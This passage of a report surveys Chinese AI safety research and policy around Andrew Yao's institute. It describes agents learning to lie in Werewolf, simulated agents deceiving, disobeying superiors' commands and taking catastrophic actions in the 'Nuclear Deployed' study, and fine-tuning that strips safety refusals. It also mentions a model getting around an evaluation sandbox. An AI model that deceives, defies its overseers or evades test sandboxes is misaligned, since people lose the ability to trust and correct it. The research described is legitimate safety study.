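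Its successor, AReaL, which IIIS built with the payments company Ant Group, is for training reasoning models. Their reward usually comes from an automatic check of whether a mathematical answer is right or a program passes its tests, not from human preferences. The bottleneck is waiting for the longest answers to finish. If seven of eight answers take a minute and the eighth takes ten, most of the processors stand idle for nine minutes. AReaL lets some processors generate answers continuously while others train on whatever has arrived, and it loads the updated model even in the middle of an answer.

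As a result, the model learns partly from answers generated by older versions of itself, which can greatly reduce performance with ordinary PPO. When Fu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *AREAL*, allowed data up to four updates old, a small model's score on a mathematics competition fell from 42.0% to 23.3%. They then changed PPO so that each update stays close to a recent version of the model, even if an older version generated the answers, and the score rose to 42.2%.

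The headline speed-up of 2.77 times is for the smallest model, whose training time fell from 41.0 hours with a synchronous version of AReaL to 14.8 hours. Compared with verl, a widely used rival, the speed-up was about 2.3 times for that model and about 1.5 times for the largest, which has 32 billion parameters.

This is capability research, and the published tests are in mathematics and coding. A laboratory could use the same tools to train a model to refuse dangerous requests, and experiments that need less computing would help academic safety groups most, because they have the fewest processors. *AREAL-DTA* (2026), an extension funded partly by a joint project of Ant Group and Tsinghua, includes an impact statement that identifies no societal consequences that "must" be highlighted. This wording is standard in machine-learning papers, so it would be unfair to read it as indifference, but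 it does show how little the field expects of people who build such tools.

### Agents that learn to bluff

Wu's group has also trained language models to play Werewolf, a party game of hidden roles. In the group's version, two of the seven players are secretly werewolves. Each night the werewolves choose someone to kill, a "seer" learns whether one player is a werewolf, and a "doctor" tries to protect one player. Each day the survivors talk and vote someone out. The villagers have to share information to find the werewolves, who have to lie to avoid being caught.

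Without extra training, language models play such games predictably. In a trial of 100 rock-paper-scissors games, GPT-4 correctly reasoned every time that it should choose at random, but it chose rock too often. *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by having the language model propose several different moves and training a small separate network to choose among them. The resulting agents won about as often as average human players.

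The newer version changes the language model itself. It sorts the model's possible statements into clusters, such as "claim to be the seer", and finds a good strategy for choosing among the clusters by having the agents play one another many times. It then fine-tunes the model towards statements that fit this strategy, using DPO in repeated rounds with fresh statements, much as the group had recommended in 2024. Xu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game*, looked at what the werewolves said after each round. At first some gave themselves away by accident. Later they stopped doing this and instead posed as the seer, invented findings about other players and shifted suspicion away from their partner.

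Werewolf rewards lying, so these results aren't evidence that models deceive people spontaneously. But training rewarded the agents for winning, not for lying itself, and they became better liars as they got better at winning. Training agents to negotiate or sell should create the same pressure. Win rates don't show whether a model that learns to bluff in the game becomes less honest elsewhere. The 2023 agents also had to judge which players were lying, a skill that could be useful for monitoring other AI systems.

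### Wei Xu and catastrophic decisions

Wei Xu's group tests directly for deception and disobedience. *Nuclear Deployed* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) traces the danger to conflicts between goals. Developers train models to be helpful, harmless and honest, but for an agent told to win a war, the most helpful move may also be the most harmful. The group built a three-stage evaluation around such conflicts, using scenarios with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, and ran 14,400 simulations across 12 models.

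Some agents took catastrophic actions, and some deceived, though no one had deliberately pushed them to. Agents also broke instructions and disobeyed their superiors' commands. Stronger reasoning often made this behavior worse, which is the most worrying result because developers, including those at IIIS, have been improving reasoning as fast as they can. Xu and colleagues, who published the paper in the *Findings* of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2025, concluded they had proved that catastrophic risks exist in autonomous agents.

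One clear case in a simulation is enough to prove that a model is able to produce such behaviour. The simulations cannot establish how likely a deployed system is to do so, because the group designed the scenarios to bring out the conflict and they are not a random sample of real use. A catastrophe also requires somebody to give the agent real authority over a weapon, with no person able to stop it.

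A common objection is that the models may have treated the scenario as fiction. This has some force, because models sometimes recognise tests and behave differently in them, but less than it would for people. A general in a war game knows that nobody will die, whereas a language model receives text whether the war is real or simulated, and may have little else to go on.

Other researchers have found mixed results. In an earlier set of war games, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), agents escalated even from neutral starting positions with no conflict under way, and occasionally used nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) tested eight frontier models on scenarios written by nuclear-policy experts. The models nearly always avoided nuclear use, although they chose nuclear threats far more often, and their answers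 frequently changed from one run to the next. Newer models may be more careful, or these scenarios may have been less likely to push them toward nuclear use. The results from Xu's group are a good enough reason not to give such agents control over weapons, but a poor basis for forecasting how the agents would behave.

### Kaifeng Lyu and safety training that wears off

Lyu did his best-known safety work at Princeton, before he joined IIIS. He wrote about how a chat model can become less likely to refuse dangerous requests after a company fine-tunes it on harmless data. One cause is forgetting, since training on a new task can overwrite what a network learned earlier. Another is that the new examples contain only requests the model should answer, so it may become more willing to answer any request.

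The remedy is to leave the safety prompt out of fine-tuning and add it only afterwards. A safety prompt is a standing instruction to be helpful but avoid harm, and it is often part of the prompt template, the fixed text that a company wraps around each user's message. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, found that this remedy preserved safety better than the natural choice of using the same template both times. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on school mathematics and then gave it 400 harmful requests. With the safety prompt present both times, the share of requests that produced a seriously harmful answer rose from 0% to 18.1%. With the safety prompt added only after fine-tuning, the share was 1.1%. Mathematics accuracy fell from 33.5% to 30.0% under the remedy, but was still far above the original model's.

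Lyu and colleagues acknowledged that it is not fully clear why this works. Plausibly, a model trained only on examples that pair the safety prompt with a harmless question and a helpful answer learns that the prompt is no reason for caution. Leaving the prompt out of training would then preserve its original effect. The method also worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo, where 4.5% of answers were seriously harmful, compared with 27.0% when the safety prompt was used both during and after training.

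A company could instead mix examples of refusals into the fine-tuning data. Adding about 2,500 examples brought the share of harmful responses close to zero for requests similar in style to those examples. But on 100 harmful requests in an unfamiliar form, a model trained and tested with the safety prompt still failed 12% of the time, even with the added examples. Leaving the safety prompt out of training reduced that to 4%.

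These figures come from old models, and the harmful requests came from categories where fine-tuned models tend to fail, so the rates are not typical of everyday use. The method takes a careful company almost no extra effort, but it does nothing against an operator who controls both the training and the prompt and wants to remove the model's refusals.

Before his move, Lyu also co-authored a study that won an outstanding paper award at the ICLR conference in 2025. The study found that safety training mostly changes the first few words of a model's answers, which helps explain why its effect is so easy to undo. The template paper is linked to IIIS through another author, Xinran Gu, who was at the institute and did the work while visiting Princeton.

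### Tianxing He and machine-written text

He joined IIIS in September 2024. His group, called the "Free-Spirited Research Group" on its Tsinghua page, studies what harms AI could bring to society and how to prevent them, and whether AI can to some extent simulate changes in human society. Safety is therefore about half the programme. The newest dated papers on He's IIIS profile are from 2024, and most of them come from his time in America, so the profile is probably a poor guide to the group's current work.

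The clearest safety contribution among them is SemStamp, a watermark for machine-written text. Earlier watermarks bias a model's choice of individual words, leaving a statistical pattern that a detector can find, but a paraphrase replaces the words and destroys the pattern. SemStamp marks the meaning of whole sentences. A program turns each sentence into a point in a space where similar meanings lie close together, and divides that space into regions. A secret rule based on the previous sentence permits only some regions for the next one, and the model redrafts the sentence until it falls in one of them. A paraphrase keeps the meaning, so it usually stays in the same region.

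To see how detection works, suppose the rule permits a quarter of the regions each time. In an unmarked text of 20 sentences, about five will fall in permitted regions by chance. The probability that 15 or more will is about four in a million. A follow-up, k-SemStamp, draws the regions around natural clusters of meaning, so that fewer paraphrases move a sentence into a different region.

Watermarks work only if whoever runs the model turns them on, and users of open-weight models don't have to. Without a watermark, a detector has to rely on style. In 2023, He and his co-authors trained such detectors on the output of various language models and found that none worked on the output of all the other models. This research can help against spam, fraud and fake reviews, but it has little bearing on loss of control.

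### Yang Yuan and the theory of reasoning

Yuan's work is the closest to Yao's own field. "Cumulative Reasoning", a 2023 paper by Yifan Zhang, Jingqin Yang, Yuan and Yao, uses a language model in three roles. A proposer suggests the next step in an argument, a verifier checks it, and a reporter decides when the accepted steps are enough for an answer. Each new step can build on any earlier step that the verifier accepted.

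An example with invented numbers shows why checking helps. Suppose a problem needs ten steps and the proposer gets each step right 90% of the time. It will get all ten right in only 35% of attempts. Add a verifier that catches nine out of ten wrong steps and never rejects a right one, and let the proposer retry after each rejection. Each accepted step is then right about 98.9% of the time, and the whole argument about 90% of the time.

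The calculation assumes that the verifier's mistakes are independent of the proposer's. If the same model both proposes and verifies, it may well overlook the errors it tends to make, and the true figure will be lower. A formal proof checker, by contrast, accepts only steps that follow from the rules.

In "On the Power of Foundation Models", also from 2023, Yuan asked what an ideal model could do with unlimited data and computing power. He used category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes objects through their relations to one another. He proved that prompts alone let such a model solve only tasks with a certain structure, while fine-tuning with enough resources removes that limit. The proof concerns what an ideal model could learn, so it doesn't establish how a real model will behave. Lyu's experiments show that fine-tuning can also undo safety training.

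Better reasoning helps somewhat with safety, because people can check the written steps and catch mistakes before anyone acts on them. But a verifier of this kind checks only whether each step follows logically, so a plan for a cyberattack could pass.

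## Has Yao's safety work influenced policy in China or abroad?

Yao and other IDAIS scientists have presented their proposals to senior Chinese officials at least twice, and some later Chinese policy resembles what they asked for. The resemblance is weak evidence of influence, because officials could have got the same ideas elsewhere and some of the policy wording is older than IDAIS. The best evidence is CnAISDA, which Yao and several other IDAIS signatories helped to build.

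### Meetings with officials and a letter from Xi

On the second day of the Beijing dialogue in March 2024, the scientists met senior Chinese officials and company heads, among them Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the AI company 01.AI. They presented their red lines and discussed existential risks, and the officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. This is the organisers' own account, it names none of the officials, and expressing enthusiasm did not commit them to anything. The Financial Times, quoted in Slashdot's *Chinese and Western Scientists Identify 'Red Lines' on AI Risks*, took the officials' presence as a signal of "tacit official endorsement" for the forum and its outcomes. It is probably right about the forum, since it would be hard to hold such a meeting in Beijing against the government's wishes. The officials' presence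 is weaker evidence that they endorsed the outcomes, because officials also go to meetings just to hear what people think.

IDAIS reports that after the Shanghai dialogue in July 2025, the scientists presented their new statement to senior officials and technology executives. That month Yao, Geoffrey Hinton, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Craig Mundie of Microsoft also met Chen Jining, the Communist Party secretary of Shanghai. Chen, a former president of Tsinghua and one of the 24 members of the Politburo, told them that Shanghai was "coordinating development with safety". Concordia AI thinks Hinton probably raised loss of control with the officials he met on that trip, but the official summaries don't record which risks anyone discussed.

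Xi Jinping wrote to Yao on 11 June 2024, three months after the Beijing red lines, but the letter does not endorse them or mention AI. Xi was replying to a letter in which Yao described his 20 years of teaching and research at Tsinghua, according to Xinhua's *Xi replies to Tsinghua professor, urging more contributions to education, science* (2024). In the full Chinese text, which Northwest A&F University reposted, Xi praises Yao's patriotism and hopes he will keep exploring ways for China to train innovative people itself, bring disciplines together and become more self-reliant in science. *President's reply seen as great honor for academic* (Zhao, 2024) reports that Yao was "extremely excited" and promised to do more for top talent and interdisciplinary work.

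The letter shows how highly the leadership regards Yao, which may still matter for safety. Three weeks later, at the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai, he gave his bluntest public warning. He compared advanced AI to a new species far more powerful than people and said, "Certainly, if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated." A scientist whom Xi has just praised can say this at a state-backed event more safely than most. The quotation comes from *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), the most detailed study of how Yao's circle works with the state. It describes Chinese academics as main channels for policy ideas, often as advisers to party leaders. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* similarly says that Chinese policy does not all come from Xi.

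### CnAISDA and the other safety organisations

CnAISDA debuted publicly in February 2025 at an event alongside the Paris AI Action Summit. The hosts were Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, led by Xue Lan, an adviser to China's cabinet, the State Council. Singer and colleagues list Yao, Xue, the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences as notable figures in building it. All four have signed IDAIS statements. The association's listed address and telephone number are at Tsinghua.

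CnAISDA is a network of existing institutions, and its main job is to represent China abroad. Britain's AI safety institute started with £50 million a year and has more than 100 staff. By contrast, as of June 2025 CnAISDA appeared to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own, and it did not test models, though some of its members did. Its website was only in English. Its name puts "safety" before "development" in English but after it in Chinese.

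Singer and colleagues consider CnAISDA a significant victory for people who had long warned of catastrophic risks, but they also think the government backed it mainly to have a place in international discussions. Together, these views suggest that Yao's group has had more effect on how China talks to other countries than on what it requires of its own developers. In July 2025, Huo Fupeng of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, became the first official to publicly confirm the government's backing.

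Most of the practical safety work happens outside IIIS:

| Organisation | Work on AI safety | Connection to Yao or IIIS |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Tests models, writes risk frameworks, trains models to reason about safety | Hosted the Shanghai dialogue together with Yao's Shanghai institute |
| Peking University's alignment laboratory (PAIR) | Studies alignment | Its head, Yang Yaodong, signed the Beijing and Venice statements |
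| Concordia AI | Surveys Chinese safety work, holds forums, helps write risk frameworks | Its chief executive, Brian Tse, signed the Shanghai statement |
| Tsinghua College of AI | Covers safety governance among its applied fields; held a safety seminar with the Safe AI Forum in March 2026 | Yao is dean |
| Tsinghua Institute for AI Industry Research | Works mainly on AI for industry; published the London statement in Chinese | Its founding dean, Ya-Qin Zhang, started IDAIS with Yao and others |
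| Tsinghua Institute for AI International Governance | Recommends Chinese AI rules, studies foreign ones, holds conferences | Xue Lan signed IDAIS statements and co-wrote the *Science* article |

The Shanghai AI Laboratory has probably done the most to turn general principles into tests and tools. Besides its risk framework, it has a project on formally verifying the code that AI agents write. Its director, Zhou Bowen, proposed a "45-degree law", under which progress should follow the diagonal on a graph of capability against safety. Huo cited this idea by name as a leading Chinese example of thinking about frontier safety. No official is known to have said the same about the IDAIS red lines, so their influence is much harder to establish.

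### What became of the IDAIS requests

The case for IDAIS influence is weakest on human control, although that is now the most prominent theme in Chinese statements. Chinese officials were calling for it before IDAIS first met in October 2023. The science ministry's 2021 ethical norms called for AI to be "always under human control", and in July 2023 China's ambassador to the UN, Zhang Jun, said people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments".

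Self-replication and power seeking are a closer match. In September 2024, six months after the Beijing dialogue, a safety framework issued under the guidance of China's cyberspace regulator included the possibility that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power. This was China's first explicit loss-of-control scenario in such a document, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report. The Beijing red lines also cover self-replication and power seeking, but only timing and similar wording connect the two texts. AI safety researchers had discussed both behaviours for years, and the Chinese drafters treated them as risks to prepare for, whereas the scientists wanted to prohibit them.

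The Venice signatories proposed early-warning thresholds in September 2024. Five months later, CnAISDA's founding document called for "early warning thresholds for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks", along with scientific consensus on red lines. Yao, Xue and Fu had all signed in Venice, and Yao's and Xue's institutes hosted the event where CnAISDA presented the document, so the ideas probably came from IDAIS. Because the document is not binding, this is evidence that IDAIS influenced a semi-official Chinese text, but not a Chinese rule.

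It is less clear whether the Venice request for emergency preparedness influenced policy. In April 2025 the Politburo held a study session on AI and afterwards called for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Xi repeated the list in July 2026, and the Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference, published by Jiemian, included it. However, party leaders had already made an "AI safety supervision and regulation system" a goal in July 2024, two months before Venice. Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, briefed the Politburo as the expert at the 2025 session, not Yao. Zheng later warned publicly that AI systems in charge of their own training could escape human control, so he may well have raised that risk with the Politburo.

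On other requests, Chinese policy is much weaker than what the scientists wanted. CHAI reported that in Oxford they proposed mandatory independent audits of frontier developers and the immediate shutdown of any system that crossed a red line, including all its copies. Chinese standards allow, but do not require, developers to commission outside safety assessments. Guidelines on AI agents from May 2026 require developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, which is useful but does not oblige them to shut anything down. The Beijing signatories wanted a third of AI research budgets to go to safety. The Global AI Governance Action Plan, released at the Shanghai conference in July 2025, calls for more safety research but sets no share, and Concordia AI could not identify any government body responsible for carrying out the plan.

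The requests conflict most directly with Chinese interests over open-weight models. The London signatories wanted governments and developers to delay the release of dangerous models, which is hard to reconcile with putting the weights online as soon as they are ready. Three months later Xi reaffirmed China's commitment to open-source AI. Fu Ying had already defended open models against Yoshua Bengio, her fellow IDAIS signatory, arguing that openness makes problems easier to find. IIIS is connected to the issue through Moonshot AI, whose founder is on its faculty. In August 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around a testing sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute.

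The dialogues may have had more effect on companies. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, where Concordia AI presented the Beijing red lines as a model, developers promised to write safety frameworks with risk thresholds. Zhipu AI was then the only Chinese company to sign, two months after its chief executive had signed the Beijing statement. 01.AI and MiniMax signed in early 2025. The heads of two of these three companies had taken part in the Beijing events. This suggests the dialogues may have had some influence, but executives who already cared about safety would be more likely both to attend the events and to sign the commitments. ByteDance, whose head of research also signed the Beijing statement, was not among the three.

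The British government's summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 is another possible explanation for all of this. China signed the declaration there, and the Carnegie Endowment (2024) found that Chinese leaders repeatedly praised the summit and that concern about catastrophic risks grew in China's AI community afterwards. IDAIS published its first statement the day before the summit opened, partly to inform talks between governments. Nobody can cleanly separate the effects of IDAIS from those of the summit, but the summit is more likely to have changed what governments say, because governments took part in it directly.

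### What Chinese leaders mean by loss of control

MIRI, an American AI safety non-profit, collected statements by Chinese leaders and scientists, including Yao, and read them as evidence that China wants to coordinate. Its main evidence is Xi's statement in July 2026 that China must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". MIRI campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligence, so it has a reason to look for willing partners. Most of the statements do not commit China to anything, and Yao's opinions do not bind the government. Xi's 2024 agreement with President Biden that AI should not control nuclear weapons is more substantial.

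Specialists contributing to the *Forum* of DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, were more cautious about the same speech. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies thought it was Xi's first known reference to loss of control from AI in particular. But she noted that "control" in Chinese policy can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology, and she was not convinced that the leaders were worried about alignment as safety researchers understand it. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group suggested that the leaders may be seeking global influence, which requires them to show that they share foreign concerns now that Chinese models are near the frontier. She gave the signatories of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, who include Yao, as an example. If Lu is right, the letter could influence Beijing's language without changing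 its leaders' views.

Later evidence favours MIRI a little. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. That is very close to the risk alignment researchers describe. But jacquesthibs (2026) points out in *Trump on superintelligence* that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view, and that its writers did not call for a slowdown. According to CNA (2026), the usual Chinese position is that AI is powerful but governable. Someone who holds that view can still take loss of control seriously, but is much less likely to want the ban on superintelligence that Yao signed.

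### Objections in China and the West

Some Chinese scientists worry more about holding AI back. Gong Ke, a prominent scientist and educator, told Caixin in October 2026 that not developing AI would be the greatest insecurity of all. He said nobody should stop progress to demand absolute safety, and that engineers should build ethical rules into their designs. Speakers at a Beijing forum three months earlier had largely accepted that absolute safety is hard to achieve and that the aim is to reduce risk as far as possible, but they also thought AI without safety constraints was seriously risky. According to ScienceNet, Zeng Yi's team had catalogued 176 kinds of harmful human behaviour and found fewer than 30 of them in current large models, which he took to mean that many risks had yet to appear. The forum speakers' position is a good response to a general complaint about caution, but a weaker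 defence of the Venice safety cases, which do demand something close to proof from the most advanced developers.

American officials have a different worry, that technical cooperation could help China improve dual-use systems. The concern is fair, because alignment methods often make models more useful too, as RLHF did. It applies less to agreeing on thresholds or reporting accidents, which don't require sharing training methods. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing*, written by American researchers, describes how they took a method for spotting early signs of loss of control to meetings in Shanghai and Beijing. It counts their private conversations with Chinese researchers and officials among the most substantive of the trip. Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher who attended the Beijing dialogue, told Silicon UK that he had found "remarkable agreement" on red lines. These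 are participants' impressions, and people who doubt the value of such meetings are less likely to attend.

Others doubt that Xi would ever agree to slow down. Just before the September 2026 summit between Xi and President Trump in Washington, Rapley (2026), in *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, imagined Xi replying that Americans who fear their own AI should do something about it. That is a serious objection to a pause, but most of what IDAIS has asked for doesn't require one. Trump was also an obstacle, and that same month he called AI safety concerns a "hoax", according to TechSpot's *Trump calls AI safety concerns a "hoax"* (2026).

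The two governments made some progress anyway. Axios reported that after the September summit the US announced a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, and Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that people should stay involved in military decisions. China's short published record of the meeting adds little detail. The incident channel resembles the incident reporting that the Venice signatories wanted, but the only link between them is timing, and governments had set up crisis hotlines long before IDAIS. Human involvement in military decisions is not among the five Beijing red lines, and its obvious precedent is Xi's agreement with Biden. Fudan University had concluded from an earlier Trump–Xi meeting in Beijing that the value of such talks for AI lay in a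 shared understanding of bottom lines rather than immediate breakthroughs.
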